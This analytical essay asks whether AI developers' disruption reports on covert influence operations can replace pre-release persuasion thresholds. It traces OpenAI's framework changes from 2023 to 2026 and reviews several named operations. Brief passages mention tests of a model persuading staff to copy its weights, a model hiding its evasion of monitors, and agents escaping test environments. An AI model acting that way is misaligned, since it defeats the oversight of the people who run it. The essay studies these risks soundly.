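# Influence-operation disruption reports as a substitute for persuasion capability thresholds

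## What a disruption report is, and what it would have to replace

A disruption report is a company's public account of a covert influence operation that it found on its own service and banned. Facebook was publishing these reports by 2019. Among AI developers, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes them too. For most of their history, the reports interested a small circle of people who study propaganda. They became more important in April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tests against a fixed limit before releasing a model. OpenAI now relies instead on usage rules and on investigations like the ones these reports describe. Whether catching misuse after release can replace testing before release is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what investigators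 can find out.

### The terms

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or a political outcome by people who conceal who they are or what they want. The content need not be false. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users generated comments and images claiming that new data centers were raising electricity bills for ordinary families. Many Americans sincerely argue about this, and OpenAI called the debate legitimate, but the operation was deceptive because it concealed who was speaking.

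A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers safeguards or blocks release when a model reaches it. Pre-deployment gating makes release depend on tests against such a threshold. For example, a hypothetical developer might decide not to release any model that can shift people's views on a policy question, after one conversation, by more than a skilled human campaigner can. If its next model beat the campaigners in a trial, the developer would hold it back until added safeguards brought the effect within that limit. The developer could do this before anyone had misused the model, and without knowing who might want to.

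In post-deployment enforcement, the provider watches how people use a released model, bans abusive accounts and shares what it has learned. In the August 2026 case, which is typical, OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, very likely in Russia, whose users wrote social media posts to promote the "International Burke Institute". The institute was a supposed expert community in Israel with its own index of national sovereignty, which favored Russia.

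So a threshold concerns what a model can do, and enforcement concerns what particular people did with it and got caught doing.

### How a provider makes a report

An investigation needs a first signal, which often comes from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that OpenAI named "No Bell", which placed pro-Russian articles in African media. OpenAI began investigating it after a lead from Meta. Other signals are slips in the text. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team, recalled that for a few months around the end of 2023 the phrase "as an AI language model" was a wonderful way to find fake accounts, because careless operators pasted it into their posts. Then the phrase became a joke and stopped being useful. Operators later learned to remove the long dashes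 that readers associate with AI text, but some left garbled sentences behind, which gave investigators something new to look for.

Starting from the first account, investigators look for others that the same people seem to control. Location can be a poor guide to which accounts belong together. In an operation that OpenAI called "Trolling Stone", the accounts were very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with more activity probably in Argentina and Kazakhstan. One user prompted in English and most of the rest in Russian. The link between them was their output, articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Investigators also often have to infer location, because operators in countries that OpenAI does not serve, such as Russia, connect through VPNs, which mask where a user is. This is why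 the reports so often use "likely" and "very likely".

A model provider also has the prompts, which a social media company lacks. Meta can see a finished post, while OpenAI can see the user asking for it and sometimes the reason. The "No Bell" user stated that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonize Donald Trump's team. In "Trolling Stone", a user pasted in the work orders, which required every fake account to post 20 times a day. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026), a CNN report, describes an extreme example, in which a Chinese law enforcement official used the chatbot as a diary of a campaign against dissidents abroad.

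Prompts do not show where the text went. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) acknowledged that the company does not always know how people distribute what its models generate. Investigators therefore search the open web for matching text. For "No Bell", they found articles on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. Searches of the university library and Norway's national research repository found no trace of him, and his photograph matched that of a St Petersburg law student. Facebook's transparency settings, which show where a Page's managers are, listed Russia and Ukraine.

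The tracing stage also finds the parts of an operation that used no AI or another developer's AI. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI found that 34 of a sample of 36 articles on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere on the internet. ChatGPT had written the advertising, but none of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models.

Then the provider bans the accounts and tells others. In 2024 OpenAI gave its industry peers detailed threat indicators (clues another company can use to recognize the same operators). In October 2026 it gave the relevant authorities information on a Russian and an Iranian operation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. In the "No Bell" case Meta removed the Facebook Pages. Nimmo says the provider's detection teams also retune their tools to the new behavior, and the lessons feed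 into model training.

Publication is the last step, and it is selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones and do not represent typical misuse. Published cases also leave out operations that nobody noticed, so readers can't use them to calculate a rate of abuse.

### The Breakout Scale

Most of OpenAI's reports on influence operations end with a rating from one to six. Nimmo (2020) introduced the scale in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper he wrote for the Brookings Institution while head of investigations at Graphika, a social media analytics firm. He reasoned that outsiders watching a live operation cannot measure changes in public sentiment, but they can watch its content move. An operation has to reach a community before it can change anyone's views there, and its spread from one community to the next leaves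 traces.

The insertion point is where the operators first plant their content, such as a Facebook group, a hashtag or a journalist's inbox. A breakout moment occurs when the message spreads organically from there into a new community, for example when a real activist retweets a troll's meme.

| Category | Evidence that it requires | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Content on a single platform that never leaves the community at the insertion point | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell back to zero within a couple of hours |
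| Two | Either breakout on a single platform, or insertion points on several platforms with no breakout | For the first, a 2019 Instagram network run by Russia's Internet Research Agency; for the second, the pro-Chinese spam network Spamouflage |
| Three | Insertion points and breakouts on several platforms, but no mainstream media coverage | The "Pizzagate" and "QAnon" conspiracy theories before the press picked them up |
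| Four | Mainstream media reproduce the content, as an embedded post or as a report | "Endless Mayfly", an Iranian operation whose fake story about Qatar's World Cup Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or other high-profile figure amplifies the message | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the content includes a call for violence | The Russian hack and leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

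Each rating describes an operation at one moment, so it can rise and later fall. According to Nimmo, the Internet Research Agency went from many platforms with little breakout in 2014 to policy impact in late 2016, and was down to a single platform by October 2019. Operations seldom stay in Category Three, because a story that spreads across several platforms tends to attract reporters, and Nimmo calls timely exposure crucial at that point. Hostile coverage still counts toward Category Four, since it introduces the operation to a new audience.

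Category Four is defined more narrowly than the table suggests. Nimmo counts an appearance only in a traditional outlet's primary form of publication, such as a newspaper article or a broadcast, and excludes media that exist mainly online. OpenAI put both "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" at the low end of Category Four because news websites had carried some of the operations' articles. That may be a looser reading, depending on which of those outlets also print or broadcast.

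A high category can also go with a small event. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organized two opposing rallies in Houston on the same day and told people to bring guns. That call to come armed is enough for a Category Six rating, but fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters turned up, against about 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. The rating is partly a tool for deciding what to deal with first. Nimmo defends the Houston rating by arguing that an investigator who had found the plan beforehand should have treated it as urgent, though he allows analysts to downgrade such cases in hindsight.

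### Output, reach, persuasion and consequence

Discussions of AI propaganda run together four quantities that can come apart completely.

Output, meaning what the operators produce, is the easiest to count. A network that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, LKM Company, published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages on some 70 fabricated news sites, according to Shivam in *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams*. Most of them drew little engagement from real readers, and Anthropic rated the campaign a Two. Nimmo's explanation, given in 2024 in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, is that generating content doesn't solve the operators' main problem, which is getting it in front of people in a way that seems credible. In something close to a natural experiment, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts from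 a Russian-linked content farm got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

Reach is how many real people outside the operation saw the content or passed it on. Raw numbers are a poor guide to it. After 2016, news outlets reported that as many as 126 million Americans could have seen Internet Research Agency material on Facebook. Nimmo points out that this figure undercounted by leaving out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and overcounted by not allowing for fake accounts that boosted the posts. Operators also distort the count on purpose. Some networks in OpenAI's first report used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

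Persuasion is a change in what somebody believes or does. The traditional way to detect it is to poll the target audience before, during and after a campaign, but an investigator who discovers the campaign halfway through is too late to run the first poll. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents the scale as an alternative that gauges impact without measuring changes in the targets' behavior. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, October 2026) treats it as settled that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but still treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

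An influence operation can have political consequences without persuading anyone. The Democratic Party emails were genuine, and the chairwoman lost her post because they became public, whether or not any voter changed sides. On a smaller scale, Lyngaas describes an effort to use forged US county court documents to get a Chinese dissident's social media account removed, which needed to reach only one moderator. Conversely, a politician may repeat an operation's line in a debate and see everyone else reject it.

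Disruption reports are hard to compare with a threshold because they mostly contain evidence on the first two quantities, and occasionally on the fourth. A persuasion test tries to measure the third, in a controlled setting, for a given model. A long run of low ratings suggests that operations have had limited reach, but it provides little evidence about how persuasive the model is.

### Five conditions for a substitution

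Enforcement can replace gating only if five conditions hold. The list is this reference's own analysis, not a standard that OpenAI or anyone else has set. If a condition fails, enforcement may still be well worth having, but it does not replace gating.

The provider must be able to see the use (visibility). It can't when operators run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and use on their own machines. The Chinese campaign in OpenAI's February 2026 report relied partly on locally run models. Operators also split work across different companies' tools. Nimmo describes a Russian operation, "Stop News", that asked ChatGPT for video scripts and then apparently made the videos with another company's tool. A gate doesn't depend on seeing how a model is used, but it covers only the developer's own model.

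Speed is the second condition: the provider has to act before the operation spreads. OpenAI said in 2024 that its AI tools had cut investigations to days from weeks or months, but that clock starts when somebody begins to look, and Nimmo observed in 2020 that investigators very seldom meet an operation at its start. The Burke Institute's operators registered their website in February 2025. OpenAI published in August 2026, by which time the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. (The date when the operators first used ChatGPT would be a fairer starting point, and OpenAI did not give one.)

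A ban must also be durable, meaning that it sets the operator back more than moving to another service would. Nimmo's *Event Replay* describes an operation whose social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks after OpenAI banned it. The accounts then resumed with text from another source, and a few months later Anthropic reported catching the same operation on its own service. This appears to be the case that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls "A2Z". The ten-week interruption was a real setback, but not a large one.

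The fourth condition, measurement, is that providers describe reach correctly. They grade operations on their own services from partial evidence, some of which comes from people who have reason to exaggerate. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators behind a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for. The Breakout Scale may also give low scores to operations that succeed without reaching many people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek virality and falls short where operators don't need wide exposure, and it cites Anthropic's 2025 call for ways to assess operations that build relationships and settle into communities.

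The last requirement is stability, meaning that a more persuasive model must not overturn the result. Nimmo's argument about distribution gives some reason for confidence, because better prose does not bring an audience. But the argument fits broadcast propaganda best. A model that is very good at changing minds one conversation at a time might make a different kind of operation worth running, and the record so far covers only the models that operators happened to use. For example, none of the influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its newer Fable or Mythos-class models. A developer that gates release tests the new model itself, before any record of its misuse exists.

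## How OpenAI replaced its persuasion threshold, 2023 to 2026

Persuasion had a gate of that kind, at least on paper, for almost sixteen months. It was part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's plan for testing new models for catastrophic risks and acting on the results. Persuasion was one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have taken persuasion seriously at the time. The Decoder quoted a then-recent tweet in which he said he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

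### Four levels of persuasion

OpenAI defined persuasive ability by which kinds of human persuasion a model could match. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast. A model can produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost, so it could mass-produce any kind of persuasion it could match.

| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's reason for the level | What the level blocked |
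|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and have little effect | Nothing |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It resembles hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which could help campaigns, marketers and scammers | Nothing |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections | Release, until safeguards brought the risk down to medium |
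| Critical | Nothing human: the content could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Further development, until safeguards brought the risk down to high, and release until it was down to medium |

OpenAI planned to score each model first without safeguards and then with them. For the first score, it would test the most dangerous version it could make, including by fine-tuning the model for the misuse in question. It would use the second score to decide whether it could release the model.

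The beta includes a worked example of a model that scores high on persuasion just after training. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which runs the tests, reports the score and its evidence, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, accepts the finding. OpenAI then can't release the model until safeguards have brought the score down to medium, and it has to protect the model from theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups. Leadership approves this plan and the board doesn't overrule it. The team keeps testing, an outside auditor confirms the result if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and OpenAI releases the model. A high score would therefore have delayed a model's release but not necessarily prevented it. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted users might be enough to bring the risk down.

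The medium and high levels were far apart. Medium meant a model about as persuasive as an ordinary op-ed, while high meant one as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI never defined more closely than somebody who can change the direction of a country. The beta had no rule for a model that outperformed most professional campaigners but fell short of a major national figure. The hypothetical developer in the previous section, which held back any model that beat skilled campaigners, was probably stricter than OpenAI ever planned to be. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels were speculative and said it expected to refine them.

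### The tests and the ratings

The beta includes a sample scorecard that has placeholders for all its results but shows what OpenAI thought a persuasion test might look like. In one design, people read articles on a political issue, some written by the model and some by humans, and the testers compare how many readers each kind persuades. In another, people have a long-running conversation with a digital "friend", which is a model for some and a real person for others.

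Other tests on the list measured whether people acted on the model's content by giving more to a charity or installing a browser extension. A third group tested whether the model could fool insiders. It would write phishing emails to employees, submit subtly dangerous research proposals to a biology laboratory, and try to persuade OpenAI's staff to copy its weights (the parameters that make up the model) to a new location. The persuasion category covered much more than propaganda because OpenAI had included deception and social engineering in it.

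The last item on the sample scorecard was the share of users who used the model for political persuasion, along with whether anyone had found an electoral campaign relying on OpenAI's models. So in 2023 OpenAI already planned to count the misuse its monitors found, as one input to a score that determined whether a model could be released. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the score but continued the monitoring.

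OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists GPT-4o, o1, deep research and GPT-4.5 among the releases for which the company had published its findings. By then its recent models had risen to medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Medium meant about as persuasive as typical human content, and it permitted release, so on those ratings the persuasion threshold had not blocked any model's release.

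The removal was less dramatic than it sounds because OpenAI's models had not yet reached the persuasion threshold. For the same reason, nobody found out how well OpenAI would have enforced the threshold against a finished model that had been expensive to build.

### The April 2025 revision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in the work. A model that reaches High in a tracked category needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

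"Research Categories" rank below these and cover abilities that do not qualify for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for them. Nuclear and radiological risks moved down to this list. Persuasion is on neither list, and OpenAI entirely dropped the ability to change the public's minds. Other parts of the old category survive. Deception appears under a research category called Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering is mentioned under Long-range Autonomy.

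OpenAI now tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
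4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not explain which of the five criteria they fail. The same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, so the third criterion is the most likely candidate, though all five are worth checking.

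### Persuasion against the five criteria

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to meet. In 2023 OpenAI described how persuasion could lead to stolen elections and captured states, although it didn't trace these paths as far as deaths or financial losses. A model could also lead to mass casualties in one or two steps, by inciting mob violence or persuading a laboratory employee to hand over a pathogen. The standard for plausibility can't be very high, because OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement on the ground that rapid acceleration could have severe consequences that are hard to predict.

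The main problem with persuasion is measuring it. A trial can show how far a conversation moves people's opinions, but that is weak evidence of its effect on an election, which also depends on who sees the content and what the other side does. The top levels of the old scale are even harder to test, because researchers can't recruit a control group of country-wide change agents. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a weapons attack or a cyberattack. They also mention research by Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories, so a model that scores high on a persuasion test could be very useful.

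Difficulty of measurement does not explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI created the research categories partly for abilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, so persuasion would have fit there if measurement was the problem.

The severity criterion measures casualties and financial damage, and an election swung by manipulation may cause neither. Read strictly, the definition excludes much of what people fear from AI persuasion, even when it succeeds. But this is a weak explanation for replacing the threshold, because the definition hardly changed. In 2023 OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals", and still included persuasion. OpenAI either lowered its estimate of what persuasion could do or began to apply its definition more literally, but it has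 not said which.

OpenAI's criterion that a risk be "net new" allows for novelty in scale, actor and cost, and cost was the whole basis of the 2023 definition. Propaganda isn't new, and a government with enough money could run a large influence campaign in 2021. But nobody could then afford a personal, patient, well-informed conversation with each of ten million voters. If a model made those conversations cheap and they worked, the risk would be net new by OpenAI's criterion.

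OpenAI's case is strongest on the fifth criterion. Influence operations usually take months to build an audience. Journalists can expose them, platforms can remove them, and people who believed a false story can later learn that it was false. Compared with the release of a pathogen, the harm is slow and at least partly reversible. Some critics answered that persuasion, unusually, can undermine its own remedy. People generally don't want to be rescued from their beliefs, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that nothing is wrong, or that it isn't persuasive. An election is also hard to rerun, even if everyone later agrees about what happened.

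Both sides of that dispute can be right because they are considering different levels of persuasive capability. Persuasion at the medium level, the level of OpenAI's models in April 2025, probably does not meet the severity and reversibility criteria. Persuasion at the old critical level would meet every criterion except perhaps measurability. A threshold is meant for abilities that models do not have yet, and OpenAI describes the revised framework as focused on future models more capable than today's. The case for dropping persuasion is much stronger for the 2025 models than for those future ones.

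### What took the threshold's place

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in three ways from then on. Under the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, it would prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. It would restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. It would also continue to investigate misuse, including by detecting and disrupting influence operations.

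The Model Spec can prevent a text from being written if the model detects the user's purpose and refuses. Covert operators try to hide that purpose, and many of their requests look innocent individually, such as those for the comments about data centers and electricity bills. The restriction on campaigning mainly deters people who care about following the terms of service, such as a consultancy with a reputation to lose. For everyone else, it gives OpenAI a reason to close the account. OpenAI therefore has to rely on investigations to deal with determined operators, and these start after somebody has used the model.

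None of the three becomes stricter because a new model is more persuasive. OpenAI may assign more investigators, but the framework doesn't require it to. Under the old arrangement, a rise in the persuasion score from medium to high would have triggered a decision automatically, but that score no longer exists.

OpenAI could have kept persuasion in its framework and named its investigators as the main safeguard. For the categories it tracks, it accepts "usage monitoring" as a possible safeguard, on the claim that monitors can catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale and within an acceptable time. It commits to finding a way to measure whether each safeguard works and to setting a level of effectiveness that the safeguard should reach. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results in a Safeguards Report before OpenAI releases a model that has reached High capability.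 OpenAI would therefore have had to show the group that its investigators were good enough for the new model. It kept the investigators when it moved persuasion out of the framework, but it no longer had to provide that evidence.

OpenAI also argued that many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". Its examples were its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops technical standards for tracing the origin of media, and its support for state bills on AI content provenance in Florida and California. The argument has some merit, because a developer's test covers only that developer's models, while a provenance standard or a law can cover a whole industry. More wary audiences would also help against human propagandists. But provenance addresses only part of the problem. A label in an image file doesn't help with text that an operator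 copies into a comment box, and knowing that a machine wrote an argument doesn't necessarily make it less convincing.

Societal responses also become less effective as models become more capable. Public education and labeling are sensible responses to large numbers of mediocre op-eds. But a society could probably do little, on short notice, about a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and the developer would be the first to know that such a model existed. A developer can both support provenance laws and test its models.

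### The reactions of 2025

The revision as a whole divided AI safety experts. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it and for its clearer risk categories. Goldman and Kahn also asked critics of the persuasion change for comment. The most cautious was Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy and governance at RAND Europe. He read the change as a shift in approach and said OpenAI might treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing rules on development and use. He added that it remained to be seen how this would turn out in politics, where AI's persuasive abilities were still contested. His reading fits what OpenAI published fairly closely.

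Courtney Radsch, whose affiliations include the Brookings Institution, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion might be existentially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or to people in authoritarian states. This is an objection to the severity criterion, because a threshold of thousands of deaths will miss harm that ruins particular people. OpenAI would presumably reply that it handles such harms elsewhere. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

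Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia, a maker of tools against AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk less priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it. The medium ratings are consistent with her description, though they don't show OpenAI's motive. When OpenAI dropped the category, its models were one level below the one that blocked release, but that level was set so high that the models may not have been close to it.

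The anonymous researcher agreed with OpenAI that it was reasonable to deal with disinformation and malicious persuasion through the terms of service. His argument is stronger against OpenAI's particular threshold than against thresholds in general, because a limit at "country-wide change agent" was close to untestable. OpenAI could have replaced it with a lower and more concrete limit, such as performance against trained campaigners in a controlled trial, but it chose to have none.

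### The Frontier Governance Framework

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's governance documents a year later under another name. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

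OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four systemic risks: cyber offense, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of human behavior, explicitly including the use of models for influence operations and election interference. The threshold for severe harm is also far lower than in the Preparedness Framework. Severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses.

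OpenAI now formally recognizes the risk of harmful manipulation but has not set a threshold for it. Cyber offense has three tiers, each with examples and a description of what a model at that level can do, and weapons also have three. Harmful manipulation has a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the area is new, and says the risks may be best addressed through measures such as post-deployment monitoring "rather than model evaluations before deployment". In an earlier passage, OpenAI states more firmly that many of the risks "are" best addressed that way.

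Newness is a weak reason for having no tiers for manipulation, since OpenAI had already published four levels for persuasion in December 2023. Those levels were rough, but so are the tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI also calls exploratory. It still wrote three of them, the highest of which describes a model that can work on its own for long periods and hide its evasion of human control from any monitor. OpenAI's researchers may have tried to draft tiers for manipulation and found nothing measurable worth putting in a legal document. If so, an account of what they tried would have been useful.

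OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and to judge this by reviewing the tiers for each systemic risk. The commitment formally covers manipulation, but manipulation has no tiers to review. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It is not clear what finding about a new model's persuasiveness would stop its release.

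OpenAI does not appear to have published a later version of either framework by mid-November 2026. If OpenAI adds tiers for manipulation, the change should be public, because the company has promised to publish material changes to the governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. In its 18 August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework after a security incident involving its own agents and signs that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and containment, not persuasion.

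The same events show that OpenAI can enforce a safety gate when it wants one, even if this delays its work. In the summer, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. By 18 November, it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted that day, gave the model as an example of needing more time to meet its safety standards.

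OpenAI can also set demanding standards for monitoring. In August it described a system for monitoring its most capable models during training and testing, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after it surfaces concerning activity. If staff cannot rule out a critical security violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Neither framework sets a comparable time limit for finding an influence operation. The comparison is a little unfair, because an agent breaking out of its test environment leaves technical traces, while a request for a political comment looks like thousands of others. But that difficulty is also a reason to doubt that monitoring alone is enough to address persuasion.

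### Safeguard or evidence

OpenAI could be claiming that its investigations are a safeguard, reducing the harm from persuasive models by catching the people who misuse them. Or it could be claiming that the investigations are evidence of low risk, because investigators have looked hard and found mostly operations with small audiences.

In April 2025, OpenAI listed its investigations among the ways it would handle persuasion risks, and in 2026 it called post-deployment monitoring a mitigation. It did not argue in either place that the investigations had shown the risk to be low. In its governance framework, OpenAI says generally that its risk assessments draw on many sources, including post-release monitoring, which would let the investigations' findings count as evidence. But OpenAI admits that it has not yet worked out how to assess manipulation risk.

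This distinction is easy to miss because the reports include ratings, which are often low. Concluding from low ratings that the threshold was unnecessary goes further than OpenAI did when it removed the threshold. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI cautions against this kind of inference. It notes that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

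The reports are the only part of the investigations that outsiders can read. OpenAI has not committed to any other measure of whether its safeguard against persuasion works, so most of the available evidence has to come from the cases the reports describe.

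## The first five operations, as OpenAI and Meta saw them in May 2024

OpenAI published its first cases while it still had a persuasion threshold. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), by OpenAI's Ben Nimmo, covers five operations that the company disrupted in the three months before publication. OpenAI said it passed what it learned to its Preparedness Framework process, so at that point the investigations supplemented the threshold.

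Two of the operations came from Russia, and the others came from China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI put one of the Russian operations in Category One of the Breakout Scale and the other four operations in Category Two, because they posted on several platforms with no breakout.

### Four operations with almost no audience

"Bad Grammar" was new to researchers. OpenAI linked it to people from Russia and named it partly for its ungrammatical English. The operators used OpenAI's models to debug code apparently meant to post on Telegram automatically. They then generated replies to specific Telegram posts, mostly about Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and American politics, and published them through at least a dozen accounts. They wrote the English replies as invented Americans from both sides of politics, who sometimes contradicted each other under the same post. Very few of the comments got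 a like or a reply, and some included the model's refusal messages. One of the channels they replied to most supposedly belonged to a conservative American veteran, but Meta had already traced it to Iran. OpenAI rated Bad Grammar a One because it seems to have stayed on Telegram.

The other Russian operation, "Doppelganger", is known for websites that imitate real news outlets. Meta had been blocking it since 2022. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), Meta's report from the same week, noted that the company had attributed it to two Russian firms. OpenAI banned four clusters of accounts that seemed to belong to different teams. Between them, the operators wrote comments in five languages for X and the joke-sharing site 9GAG, translated Russian articles, polished French ones and turned German ones into Facebook posts. A typical 9GAG post got 5 to 10 upvotes,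 mainly from the operation's own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes. Typical posts on X had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, so the shares were probably fake. The operators once put a comment about Ukraine on footage from Gaza and posted it in 9GAG's channel for motor vehicles.

The Chinese operation, "Spamouflage", has been running since at least 2019, and Meta has linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Its operators used OpenAI's models to debug code, summarize posts by critics of the Chinese government and write articles and comments, mainly in Chinese. In April 2024 they attacked the dissident Cai Xia on X with a post and a string of replies, all from their own accounts. Some of the operation's posts had no views except those from OpenAI's investigators.

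Spamouflage's low rating doesn't reflect one kind of harm. The operators also used a model to fix the code of a website, revealscum.com, where they published personal information about members of the Chinese diaspora whom they called traitors. OpenAI's models didn't write that material, but a site like this can frighten the people named on it even if hardly anyone else visits.

The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) is an Iranian entity that researchers had studied since 2018. People acting for it used OpenAI's models to write and proofread long articles in English and French, along with headlines and tags, for its website. One article's tags included the chatbot's reply to the request for tags. The FBI had seized IUVM's earlier web addresses in 2020, and platforms had repeatedly removed its accounts. Its remaining accounts had 10 followers on TikTok, 76 on VKontakte and 274 on Odnoklassniki.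 OpenAI still rated IUVM higher than Bad Grammar because it was active on more than one platform.

OpenAI concluded that none of the five operations seemed to have meaningfully increased its engagement or reach by using the models. Ideally, a claim about what AI added would rest on figures from before and after the operators adopted it, but OpenAI didn't publish any. Years of earlier research on Doppelganger and Spamouflage had found almost no real audience, which is a reasonable baseline. Bad Grammar had no such research behind it. Still, AI can't have added much when engagement was this close to zero.

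### Zero Zeno from two sides

The fifth operation belonged to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. OpenAI called it "Zero Zeno", with "Zeno" for the founder of Stoic philosophy and "Zero" for the amount of engagement it got. Meta reported on the same operation that week, and the two companies listed the same four websites, which makes it possible to compare what each could see.

| | OpenAI | Meta |
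|---|---|---|
| Text | Requests for articles, comments and replies to the operation's own posts | Published comments, some of them "likely" AI-generated |
| False identities | Requests for invented people of a given age, gender and location | 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and one Group |
| Audience | Public engagement on posts that were still online | About 500 followers on the Pages and 2,000 on Instagram, and fewer than 100 members in the Group |
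| Faked popularity | Replies that the operators generated to their own posts | Likes and followers that they apparently bought from Vietnam |
| Plans | Signs of a coming campaign in Ghana | None reported |

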